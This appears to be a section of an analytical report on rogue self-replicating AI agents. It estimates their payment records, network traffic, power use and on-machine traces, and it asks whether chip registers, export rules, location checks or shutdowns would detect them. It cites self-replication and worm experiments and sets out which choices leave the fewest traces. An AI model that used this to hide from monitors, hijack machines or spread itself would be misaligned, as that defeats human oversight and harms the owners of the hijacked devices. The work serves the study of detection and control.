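A provider has each renter's account, payment details and billing history. Since Runpod charges by the second, it must also record when each machine starts and stops. These records can be used to identify an agent's machines once somebody has a reason to look, and the provider can then switch them off. The records are much less likely to give anyone that reason. A customer with one A100 and a bill of $1,526 looks like any small software company, and how far a provider must check a customer's identity depends on the law. An agent's records may also be spread across several providers. The four machines in the chain that Air and colleagues ran came from three providers, so none would have seen more than two.

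Buying the hardware leaves a purchase record, usually with a name and a delivery address, and running it raises the electricity bill at that address. Neither the record nor the bill distinguishes someone who runs an agent from someone who plays games.

When an agent hijacks a machine, there is no purchase to appear in payment records. The evidence is on the victim's side, in a machine that runs hot, a higher power bill or an unexplained cloud invoice.

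Running a very large model requires larger payments, which give payment checks more to examine. Runpod rents clusters of up to 64 GPUs with no commitment, and 64 H100s are just enough to hold the weights of the 10-trillion-parameter model in the 2024 forum debate, with almost no memory left over. They cost $307 an hour, or about $224,000 a month. A cluster of 64 B200s, a newer chip with 180 GB of memory, would hold the model comfortably for about $448,000 a month. An agent running this model would have to raise more than $200,000 every month and pay it to a company that knows which account the money came from.

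## How much network traffic an agent produces

An agent on a gaming PC or a hacked server may leave no rental record, but it still shares a network connection with other devices. The agent's traffic depends mainly on whether it is copying itself. The model weights are usually the largest thing an agent transfers, and an agent that stays on one machine transfers them at most once.

### Copying the weights

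The time a transfer takes depends on the size of the file, $S$ bytes, and the speed of the connection, $B$ bits per second:

$$t = \frac{8S}{B}$$

A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight is a 13.5 GB file. A home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second (Mbit/s) takes an hour and a half to send it. The table compares this with the time at 1,000 Mbit/s, an ordinary speed between servers.

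| What the agent copies | Size | At 20 Mbit/s | At 1,000 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 50 KB | under 1 second | under 1 second |
| Gemma 3 1B, 4 bits | 0.77 GB | 5 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4 bits | 4.5 GB | 30 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 1.5 hours | 2 minutes |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 16 bits | 54 GB | 6 hours | 7 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, as Palisade copied it | 119 GB | 13 hours | 16 minutes |

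In most of Palisade's successful runs, the 119 GB never crossed a real network, because Air and colleagues ran the agent and its target in two containers, which are isolated environments on the same computer. In a smaller share, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead. In the run across four rented machines, the weights travelled between the machines over the internet. Each step took 54 minutes on average, so if the agent copied Qwen3.6-27B at 16 bits, the links must have averaged at least 133 Mbit/s, even if the transfer filled the whole step. That run's three copies would have taken at least 18 hours from a home connection.

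Large files can be hard to transfer even within one server. Across the three steps that Air and colleagues tested with the 122-billion-parameter model, its agents located the 119 GB of weights 85 times and got them onto the target 47 times. The 27-billion-parameter model transferred its weights all 27 times. Timeouts during transfer were a common cause of failure. But the models also differ in skill, and a better agent could overcome the problem of file size. Claude Opus 4.6 got the same 119 GB onto the target in all 35 of its attempts, though it sometimes downloaded the weights instead of copying them.

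Downloading the weights from a public site moves the traffic from the slow upload side of a home connection to the faster download side. At 200 Mbit/s, 13.5 GB takes nine minutes to download, and the machine that started the copy uploads almost nothing. On a PC, such a download looks like ordinary use, since many people download open-weight models and video games are often larger, but it is more unusual on a television box.

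If the old and new machines are in the same home, the weights cross only the local network and never reach the internet provider. If the new machine already has a suitable model, the agent copies only its instructions, its harness and any missing inference software, which can add several gigabytes on a GPU server.

A slow connection would hardly delay a replicator that runs on cheap devices. Sending Qwen3.5-9B takes half an hour at 20 Mbit/s, while Zhou and Freeman estimate that setting up inference on a new device takes 28 to 51 hours.

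### Text and tools

English text takes up about 4.5 bytes per token, so a model produces about 135 bytes per second at 30 tokens per second and about 330 at 74. A high-definition video stream at 5 Mbit/s delivers 625,000 bytes per second, roughly 2,000 to 5,000 times as much. Sending token IDs instead of text could reduce the model's traffic further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a conservative estimate of 17 bits per token, enough to identify any token in a vocabulary of 131,072.

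A self-contained agent produces less than a few hundred bytes of network traffic a second, because its plans, checks and notes stay on its own machine. Only the commands and messages it sends to other machines use the network.

An agent's tools can produce far more traffic than the text it writes. A web page with images and scripts is often around 2.5 MB, so an agent that opened one a minute in a full browser would download 3.6 GB a day, about 300 times the size of the text it could write in that time. If it fetched only the text of each page, at perhaps 50 KB, it would download 72 MB a day. The choice of browsing tool can therefore affect a lone agent's traffic more than the choice of model.

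This traffic comes in bursts. In *ANT* (2026), a dataset of 276,417 two-way network flows recorded on the user's side while agents worked, the bursts occur near the start of each action. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes how the pattern varies with the task, even when the traffic is encrypted. A web search produces one burst when the agent retrieves pages and another when it summarises them. Image generation starts with a text description, followed by a wait and then a large outbound burst. Plain conversation produces fairly uniform traffic.

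Those patterns come from traffic between users and agent services. A self-contained agent would still produce the burst for retrieving pages, but it would write the summary locally, which creates no network traffic. Its traffic would look more like that of a program visiting websites at irregular intervals, with pauses that depend on how fast the model runs.

### Questions to a model elsewhere

A relayed agent, which keeps no weights on its own machine, has to send its reasoning over the network. Suppose each call contains 2,000 tokens of input and 400 of output, or about 11 KB in total. At 300 calls per target, the agent exchanges 3.2 MB with the model for each machine it attacks. Copying a 13.5 GB model would take about 4,000 times as much traffic. If the agent kept a model writing at 30 tokens per second all day, it would exchange about 70 MB.

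Those figures depend on how much text the harness sends each time. A simple harness sends the whole history again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the total sent after $n$ steps is

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{n(n+1)}{2} \text{ tokens}.$$

After 50 steps, the agent has sent about 1.3 million tokens, or 5.7 MB, although the history contains only 50,000 tokens. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026) cites work showing that agents can reuse earlier input if the server caches it. The GPU then doesn't have to process the same text twice, but traffic falls only if the agent also stops resending that text. Guan and colleagues' harness avoids much of the growth by selecting a small part of its stored findings for each call.

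Streaming an answer also adds traffic, because each burst of tokens carries its own labels and headers. *MINT* (2026), a set of traffic recordings from three AI providers, models a streamed answer as a wait followed by small bursts of tokens, and an unstreamed answer as a wait followed by something like a file transfer. If every token arrived separately with 300 bytes of labels and headers, 30 tokens per second would produce about 9,000 bytes a second, or almost 800 MB a day. An agent has no reader waiting for the first words, so it doesn't need streaming.

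In the Toronto worm's design, only copies on machines without a GPU send questions over the network, so this traffic is concentrated at the GPU machines. A GPU machine that served five such copies at 70 MB a day each would exchange about 350 MB a day. That is still little data, but the machine would be in regular contact with five other infected machines.

Distance barely slows a relayed agent. At 30 tokens per second, a 400-token answer takes about 13 seconds to generate, so an extra tenth of a second to send the question and return the answer is negligible.

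### A model split across several machines

A split model sends much more data than a relayed agent, because the machines exchange the model's intermediate results instead of text. For each token, every machine except the last passes on a list of numbers, called a vector. The size of this message is

$$V = \text{numbers in the vector} \times \text{bytes per number}.$$

Models of around 30 billion parameters typically use vectors of a few thousand numbers. With 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, $V$ is 8,192 bytes, nearly 4,000 times the 17 bits needed for the token itself. $V$ grows much more slowly than the parameter count. The estimate for the 10-trillion-parameter model in the 2024 forum debate was about 32 KB, which is four times as large for several hundred times as many parameters.

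At 0.39 tokens per second, the speed of the 15 television boxes, each link would carry about 3,200 bytes a second while the model was writing. Reading a prompt produces more traffic because all of its tokens are available at once. A 2,000-token prompt sends 16 MB over every link. The boxes would need nearly six minutes to process it, even with all of them busy, which keeps the rate below 50,000 bytes a second. Bandwidth matters most when a faster group reads a long prompt. A group of PCs might process the same prompt in one second, but a 20 Mbit/s connection would need 6.6 seconds to send the data.

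While the model is writing, delay matters more. The group cannot start on the next token until the current one has passed through every machine. If a model is split over $n$ machines, the computing takes $c$ seconds in total and a message takes $d$ seconds to travel between two machines, then each token takes about

$$t = c + nd + (n-1)\frac{8V}{B}.$$

The middle term includes the trip that returns the finished token to the first machine. For example, suppose four home PCs together need 40 milliseconds of computing per token, with a delay of 50 milliseconds between machines and uploads of 20 Mbit/s. Each token takes 250 milliseconds, so the group writes 4 tokens per second. Uploads ten times faster would raise this only to 4.1, whereas halving the delay would raise it to 6.7.

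*Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025) also reports that the delay grows with the number of stages. Splitting by layers is still better over slow connections because it sends less data than other ways of dividing a model.

Software can hide some of the network delay. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) tested a model split between two PCs with simulated delays. A plain version fell below conversational speed once the delay exceeded about 25 milliseconds per hop. An improved version stayed above that speed up to 100 milliseconds, where it was four times as fast as the plain one. It handled two requests at once and used speculative decoding, in which a quick method guesses the next few tokens and the full model checks them together. One trip across the network can then yield several tokens.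 At a delay of 100 milliseconds, guessing ten tokens at a time worked best. Ten vectors come to 82 KB, which takes 33 milliseconds to send at 20 Mbit/s. The technique therefore saves time by using more bandwidth, and some of the data it sends is for guesses that turn out to be wrong.

An agent working alone doesn't need conversational speed, so a model split across distant servers remains usable even when long delays slow it down. PETALS, a 2022 system, ran models across distant servers that each had only a few gigabytes of graphics memory. According to *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025), which builds on PETALS, this was much faster than keeping the model on one machine and repeatedly loading weights from slower storage.

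If one site processes the prompt and another generates the answer, the first has to send the second the model's whole working memory for the context, so bandwidth matters more than the delay caused by distance. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) models this arrangement for data centres 1,000 km apart, using a 70-billion-parameter model and a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. The first token takes 9.75 seconds to appear over a shared link of 10 gigabits per second, and 1.38 seconds over a 400-gigabit link. When users can tolerate such waits, distance accounts for less than 2% of the wait, even at 4,000 km.

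Small agents have little reason to work this way. At the 131,000 bytes per token calculated earlier for a 64-layer model, a 2,000-token context occupies 262 MB, which takes 105 seconds to upload from a home connection. The same context is only 9 KB as text, and the second machine can rebuild the working memory from that. A relayed agent can therefore also switch to a new GPU machine without moving much data.

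### Searching for new machines

A replicating agent without a list of targets must search for them, which takes very little data but many connections. A message that checks whether one service is running on one device is about 60 bytes. A typical home network has 254 possible addresses, so checking 100 services at each takes 25,400 messages and 1.5 MB, less than a web page. During this search, a device that normally contacts one or two servers would try to reach every address on its network.

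An agent also has to repeat the search. When the Toronto worm used up its allotted steps for breaking into a machine, it went back to searching the network for another. Its copies also exchanged messages to reserve targets, so that no two attacked the same machine, and to share any passwords they found. These messages are small and not essential, but they create regular contact between infected machines that might not otherwise communicate. Guan and colleagues did not try to minimise the worm's network footprint, so its behaviour does not show how few connections a worm needs.

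### Persisting and spreading compared

Sending one 13.5 GB copy of a model uses as much data as a relayed agent would exchange with its model in more than six months. An agent that browses constantly with a full browser would download that much in less than four days. However, browsing mostly downloads data, while sending a copy uploads it, and uploads that large are less common. How noticeable either is depends on who monitors the connection.

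An agent usually produces little network traffic just by continuing to run, but a model split across devices is an exception. Fifteen television boxes sharing a model could complete about 63 calls a day of the same size as before, sending 1.2 GB over each link. The 14 links would carry 17 GB a day in total, more than the 13 GB needed to copy the model once. If the boxes were in different homes, that traffic would cross the internet every day the agent ran.

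Spreading can also produce little traffic if the new machines already have a model or send their prompts to one hosted elsewhere. The remaining traffic comes from searching for targets and trying to break into them, which an agent that doesn't spread has no need to do.

The table assumes a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight, except for the split model, which is the one on the television boxes.

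| Traffic | Lone agent that persists | Agent that replicates | Timing | When it is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 13.5 GB once, or none if already installed | 13.5 GB per self-contained copy | One long transfer, 1.5 hours at 20 Mbit/s | When a machine must run a model it doesn't have |
| Instructions and harness | Once, at set-up | 50 KB of instructions plus the harness, per copy | Usually seconds | For every new copy |
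| Questions to a model elsewhere | None if self-contained, about 70 MB a day if relayed | About 3 MB per target if relayed | Short bursts with pauses | When the agent has no local model |
| Links within a split model | About 1.2 GB a day per link | The same for each group of devices | Small messages for every token, more when reading | When no single device can run the model |
| Web pages | 72 MB to 3.6 GB a day at one page a minute | The same for each copy that browses | Bursts as pages load | When the agent's work involves the web |
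| Search for machines | None | About 1.5 MB per sweep of a home network | Thousands of short connections | When nobody supplies the targets |

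## What controls on computing hardware can and cannot see

Most controls on computing hardware apply only above a certain amount of computing power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a draft treaty that states its limit in H100-equivalents. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI that far surpasses humans. US export rules instead use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

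$$990 \times 16 = 15{,}840 \text{ TPP}.$$

An A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second, or 4,992 TPP, which is 0.32 H100-equivalents. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. The table compares four agents with the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents and with the limit of 12 million TPP (about 758 H100s) that the US government introduced in November 2026.

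| Agent's hardware | H100-equivalents | Share of the 16-H100 limit | Share of the 12-million-TPP limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rented A100 | 0.32 | 2% | 0.04% |
| One gaming PC | 0.1–0.33 | 0.6–2% | 0.01–0.04% |
| A hacked company server with eight H100s | 8 | 50% | 1% |
| Two million television boxes | 40 | 250% | 5% |

Only the boxes exceed either limit, and only if someone adds them all up. A single box amounts to 0.00002 H100-equivalents.

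### Limits on training

Some rules depend on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and gives its developer extra duties. Scher and colleagues' draft proposal would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval for those above $10^{22}$.

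Running a finished model does not count towards these totals, and it would make little difference if it did. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a 27-billion-parameter model that writes 30 tokens per second all year performs

$$2 \times 27 \times 10^9 \times 30 \times 3.15 \times 10^7 \approx 5.1 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations}.$$

The agent would need almost 200 years to reach $10^{22}$ operations, or about 18 years if it also read ten tokens for every one it wrote. Adapting a model for the job also takes little computation. Training needs roughly six operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens of examples takes about $1.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations, less than a six-thousandth of the level at which the draft requires approval.

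The draft also bans further training above $10^{23}$ operations for models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues think it is feasible to prevent large changes to these models, but not to prevent people from using them, because so many of the weights are already public.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 briefly placed certain model weights themselves under US export control. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed most of it, including the part on weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

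### Checks on cloud customers

The same November rule created the 12-million-TPP limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, now requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than this amount to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

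BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. BIS (2026) says the new rule should stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. The rule does not cover an agent running on one A100, because reaching the rule's threshold would take about 2,400 of those cards, and the agent's customer record would also have to point to one of the listed countries.

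An identity check on every customer, whatever the size of the order, would come closer. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* ("know your customer"), from 2024, would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, and it also contained provisions on training large models. It was still a proposal in March 2025, and by then President Trump had revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. The Cloud Security Act, a much less demanding bill that two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

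Even a mandatory identity check would establish only who opened the account, not what program is running on the rented machine. If an agent uses a stolen account, the verified name is the victim's.

Nvidia now asks companies that rent out its GPUs for a list of their customers, and the capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips, according to a report by The Information relayed in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia has not published the requirements. A customer list submitted for an order of thousands of chips probably won't include someone who rents one GPU by the second.

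### Registers of chip clusters

Scher and colleagues' draft would make governments register every "covered chip cluster", defined as any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each country would move its clusters into declared facilities and submit a list of their locations, chip types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Smaller sets could stay where they are, unmonitored, as long as nobody combined them.

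The threshold of 16 H100s is based mainly on the limits on training. At half their 8-bit capacity, 16 H100s need 7.3 days for $10^{22}$ operations and two years for $10^{24}$, so an unregistered cluster is impractically slow for a banned run. Very few individuals own that much hardware. Scher and colleagues also expect a lower threshold would be harder to enforce.

A rented A100 usually sits in a data centre with far more than 16 H100-equivalents, so the register would include the chip, but the agent could still go unnoticed. Inspectors at a declared facility might have cameras, measurements of power and network use, and the operator's statement of what the chips are doing, and they could rerun a stated job to see whether the result matches. But they would be looking for banned training, and the draft allows people to keep running existing models. It also suggests slowing the connections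 between chips, which makes training impractical but permits inference, and this would not affect an agent that fits on one chip.

A hacked company server is the most likely of the four to be exposed this way. One server with eight H100s is below the limit, but Scher and colleagues give three such servers in one building as an example of a covered cluster. If the company had to account for all the work its chips did, an agent's activity would be undeclared work. That activity would be harder to notice if the agent used only a small part of a busy chip.

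The television boxes are a harder case because of how the draft defines a cluster. Ordinary processors count if someone can configure them to run AI, but the chips must also share a location, have connections between machines that add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or be "networked to perform workloads together".

Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because home connections are slower than that, but their definition adds the connections together, and 1,250 home connections at 20 Mbit/s reach that total. Taken literally, the definition could include almost any large group of home devices that exchange data. The third condition, that the devices perform a workload together, is more relevant. Fifteen boxes that share a model certainly meet it, but they amount to only 0.0003 H100-equivalents. Two million boxes amount to 40 H100-equivalents, but they are a single cluster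 only if their 133,000 separate copies of the model count as performing one workload. There is a good argument that they do if the copies divide targets among themselves, as the Toronto worm's copies did.

The answer would hardly matter in practice, because an inspector would have no address to visit and the boxes' owners would not know they had anything to declare. A limit on the total computing power under one agent's control would include the boxes on paper, unlike a limit per site, but with either limit someone would first have to find and count them.

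### Location checks and remote shut-off

Export rules, such as BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), apply when someone ships a chip. Location checks would extend control past shipment, mainly to catch smuggling to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. In mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that the Senate might include in the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

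The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and lets it choose among methods, including periodic inspections and location signals (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner might have time to move chips before the inspectors arrive.

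In the usual design for location signals, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could implement the requirements.

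These checks would not find an agent even if they worked perfectly, because hacking a chip does not move it from the building where its paperwork says it should be. The bill also covers only chips that go abroad, and it targets advanced AI chips, not the processors in television boxes.

Remote shut-off is at an earlier stage. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty lists it among the methods for supervising declared facilities, so that the treaty's governing council could disable chips whose use nobody can verify. They cite a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that developing a version that withstands covert attempts by states to break it would take two to five years, though weaker versions might take only months. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since then, but they think engineers could fit the mechanism to existing chips in one to two years if authorities already knew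 where the chips were.

A switch of this kind could stop an agent on a rented A100 or a hacked server, but only after someone had identified the chip. At that point, the cloud company or the server's owner could turn the machine off anyway. The switch would help most if the owner refused or couldn't be reached, or if authorities had to stop many chips at once.

### Power, heat and satellite images

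Large data centres are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues expect that anyone could find a site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents from its buildings and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Thermal satellite images can help, because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat.

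Smaller deployments are harder to find by their power use. Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling might double that. On this assumption, 10,000 H100s draw 14 megawatts, about as much as a small town, and sixteen draw 22 kilowatts, about as much as two or three home chargers for electric cars. A gaming PC at 700 watts draws less than many electric heaters. Running continuously for a month, it uses about 510 kilowatt-hours, more than half of what an average American household uses, but the electricity meter does not record what the power was for.

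Power use is even less helpful for detecting the boxes. If a heavy load adds 5 watts to each box's power use, two million of them use an extra 10 megawatts, as much as about 7,000 H100s in a data centre. The 40 H100s that match the boxes' computing power would use only 56 kilowatts. The boxes therefore use about 180 times as much electricity for the same computing power, but the increase in each home is less than a light bulb uses.

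US regulators will soon have more information about large sites. On 16 July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes power grid standards, to draft mandatory ones for "computational loads". Wilson, Li and Grostefon (2026), in *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*, explain that such sites can disturb the grid because they are large and sensitive to changes in voltage and frequency. "Computational loads" covers power demand from servers, storage and networking hardware, according to National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026), so it includes many sites unrelated to AI.

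Modern Action's *FERC ordered reliability rules for data centers and other large computing loads* (2026) gives 31 December 2026 as the deadline for both the reliability standards and the registration rules. A list of large computing sites could help authorities find an undeclared data centre, but not a gaming PC.

### Shutting down data centres or networks

If nobody can find the individual machines, a government might consider shutting down all the infrastructure they could be using. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme measures against a rogue AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. The measures are a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue one. Vermeer chose options that one country could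 in principle carry out quickly and alone.

According to Deep News' summary of the findings, *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none of the three options is reliable. All have very uncertain effects, could themselves do catastrophic damage, and would be extremely hard to carry out. Vox reports Vermeer's complaint that people propose such wild options as if they were workable.

An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the ground would damage electronics over a wide area, along with hospitals, power grids and the equipment needed to repair them. Copies of the agent outside the area would survive, and some inside it might too.

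An internet shutdown stops relayed agents and models split across several homes. An agent with its own weights on a gaming PC keeps running but cannot leave its local network. When the connection returns, they can all resume.

The shutdown would therefore achieve little unless people used the time to clean machines. If they cleaned 5% of infected devices each day for two weeks, about half the population would remain. If it then went back to doubling every three days, it would return to its original size in about three days. The shutdown would also make cleaning harder, because defenders distribute repairs over the same network.

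Shutting down data centres is more practical, particularly if chips are in a few known places. Scher and colleagues count easier shutdown as an advantage of gathering chips into declared facilities. A shutdown would stop an agent on a rented A100, along with every other customer's work in the building, but would leave gaming PCs and television boxes running.

Governments would also need to know who or what was responsible for an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials advising the president on a worldwide cyberattack. The officials learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only in the second round, set about a week later. Attribution emerged as a key need. Without it, a government could hardly justify switching off a data centre, let alone the internet.

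### The four cases compared

The US remote-access rule and the EU's training limit are the only measures in the table that were law in December 2026, and neither would detect any of the four agents.

| Control | Status in December 2026 | Rented A100 | Gaming PC | Hacked company server | Two million TV boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | EU law; stricter limits in a treaty draft | No | No | No | No |
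| US limit on remote access, 12 million TPP | In force since 19 November | No | No | No | No |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | US proposal from 2024 | Gives a name if the customer is foreign | No | No | No |
| Register of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Treaty draft | Lists the chip but not the agent | No | Possibly, if the site is above the limit | Perhaps on paper, but nobody could locate them |
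| Chip location checks | US bill under negotiation | No | No | No | No |
| Remote shut-off | Treaty draft | Could stop it once someone finds it | No | Could stop it once someone finds it | No |
| Power, heat and satellite images | Used for large sites; US grid rules due 31 December | No | No | No | No |
| Internet shutdown | Subject of research only | Cuts off outside contact | Keeps running locally | Keeps running locally | Stops copies split between homes |

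### What defenders of these controls reply

These controls were designed for frontier training runs and services with millions of users, not for catching one agent on one card. MIRI deliberately set its limits to exclude most household use. Scher and colleagues say their plan depends on governments acting before anyone has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm simply by running. After that, they say, governments would have to control inference too, which would take "more invasive measures".

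Limits on training would also hold back small agents indirectly. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. On that much text, a 27-billion-parameter model takes about $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, nearly six times the draft's threshold for banning training. Even a 9-billion-parameter model takes about $1.9 \times 10^{24}$. If governments enforced the draft, companies could not keep releasing better small models trained this way. Zhou and Freeman assume in their forecast that small models will keep improving. Models that people have already downloaded would remain available.

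Another reply, close to Ngo's argument, is that hardware controls limit how far a rogue population can grow. If most data-centre GPUs were in supervised facilities, there would be fewer poorly guarded company servers to hack. The Toronto results suggest that a relayed worm grows exponentially only while it keeps capturing GPUs. Without data-centre GPUs, agents would have to rely on household hardware, and two million television boxes provide only 40 H100-equivalents. Millions of hacked gaming PCs would provide far more, but infecting that many would take a much larger campaign than any in the experiments.

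I think this is the best argument for the controls, though the draft's limit allows more than it appears to. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of graphics memory, enough to run a 2-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight with some room for context. They could instead run a small model for about 700 agents at once, assuming each agent needs 30 tokens per second and each H100 produces the 1,300 tokens per second that Zhou and Freeman's comparison implies. The draft sets no limit on the number of such sites. Its limit would do more to stop an agent that needs a 10-trillion-parameter model, since the weights alone take 64 H100s.

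Governments could also lower the limit. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possibility, and in an emergency their draft lets the head of the treaty's technical body change the number at once, for up to 30 days. They expect pressure to lower it, because by one estimate the computation needed to train a model to a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep up, the limit would have to fall just as fast:

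$$16 \rightarrow 5.3 \rightarrow 1.8 \rightarrow 0.6 \text{ H100-equivalents after three years.}$$

After 3.5 to 4.5 years, it would be down to a single consumer PC. Scher and colleagues want to restrict AI research partly to stop this trend. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they consider it morally undesirable to try.

### What lower limits would cost

A limit of 8 would still miss a single server with eight H100s, because the draft covers only clusters above the limit. A limit of 1 would cover nearly every company server with several data-centre GPUs. Many more universities and small firms would have to register, but this looks manageable because they have addresses and purchase records.

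H100-equivalents stop being a useful measure below 1. An A100 counts as 0.32 and the fastest PCs in MIRI's range as 0.33, so any limit low enough to include the A100 also includes those PCs. Memory separates them better. Scher and colleagues point out that AI chips have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which current gaming cards lack. Based on Guan and colleagues' estimate of shipments, a register of all data-centre GPUs would have roughly 15 to 20 million entries. Most of the chips are in large data centres whose owners are easy to identify. With such a register, authorities would know where the chips are but not what runs on them.

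Consumer cards would be much harder to register. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of desktop graphics cards a year, so a register of all those in use could easily have 100 million entries. Cards already in people's homes would be missing unless their owners reported them, and second-hand sales would soon make entries out of date. Even a complete register would show only who owns a card that could run an agent, not whether the card is running one.

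To find the agents, a government would have to monitor what the cards do. If 10,000 of the 100 million cards hosted a rogue agent and one owner in 100 ran a language model at home for their own purposes, a monitor that recognised every language model without error would raise 1,010,000 alarms. About 99% of them would concern people who had done nothing wrong. If only one owner in 1,000 ran a model, about 91% of the alarms would still be false.

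A hobbyist's agent and a rogue one can use the same card for the same arithmetic, so better measurements of the hardware would not be enough to distinguish them. An investigator would need to know who gave the instructions and what the program does with the answers. Getting that information automatically means inspecting the contents of private computers, including those of people who run a model at home to keep their data to themselves. The monitoring software would need deep access to 100 million machines, and anyone who hacked it, including an agent, could gain the same access.

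The register would cover television boxes only if its limit fell to 0.00002 H100-equivalents. Almost every phone, laptop and smart television exceeds that, so the register would have billions of entries. Governments could address the boxes more effectively by banning the sale of any with an open debug port, since Zhou and Freeman's spreading test depended on one.

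## Finding agents by network monitoring and on the machine itself

A register of graphics cards cannot show what each card is doing, but a person with access to the machine can check. An agent also has to use the network at some point, where a company's security staff or an internet provider may notice it. Detecting an agent does not guarantee that anyone will remove it, and the best evidence on removal comes from an older kind of malware.

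### Signs on the machine

A self-contained agent has to hold a language model in memory and run it, so the machine's owner might notice a busy graphics card, less free memory, more heat and fan noise, a file of several gigabytes, or inference software they don't remember installing.

The most obvious check, load on the graphics card, can miss an agent that works only part of the time. If an agent attacks one target a day, writing 120,000 tokens at 30 tokens per second, the card is busy for 67 minutes, or about 5% of the day. Someone who checked at a random moment would see nothing unusual 19 times out of 20. Heat and power use follow the load, so checking them reveals no more. At 700 watts, 67 minutes of work adds about 14 cents to the day's electricity bill.

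Memory use is a steadier sign, because the weights normally stay in graphics memory between calls to avoid the delay of reloading them. A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight fills more than half of a 24 GB card even while the agent is idle, and the owner may notice that games run badly or won't start.

Security software could recognise published weights by their hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, because the files are identical wherever people download them. Each quantised or altered version has a different hash, so the software would need a long list and would still miss private versions. Finding the weights on a PC is weak evidence of an agent, since hobbyists have the same files and some PCs come with a model installed. A language model on a printer or a television box is much less likely to have an innocent explanation.

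How useful any sign is depends on what the machine normally does. A company can list the programs that each server is supposed to run and investigate anything else. Even a single alert for inference software is worth following up on a payroll server, but the same alert would go off all day on a machine-learning team's server.

A small device that hosts a relayed agent shows almost none of these signs, because the model runs elsewhere. Defenders would have to find the harness on the device or notice the device's regular contact with a GPU machine.

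### What the experimental agents left behind

Guan and colleagues report that the Toronto worm left three consistent traces. Its copies reported back at intervals through ports (numbered channels for network connections) that ordinary services don't use. It added its own login keys to the machines it took over. It also tried the same stolen passwords on one machine after another.

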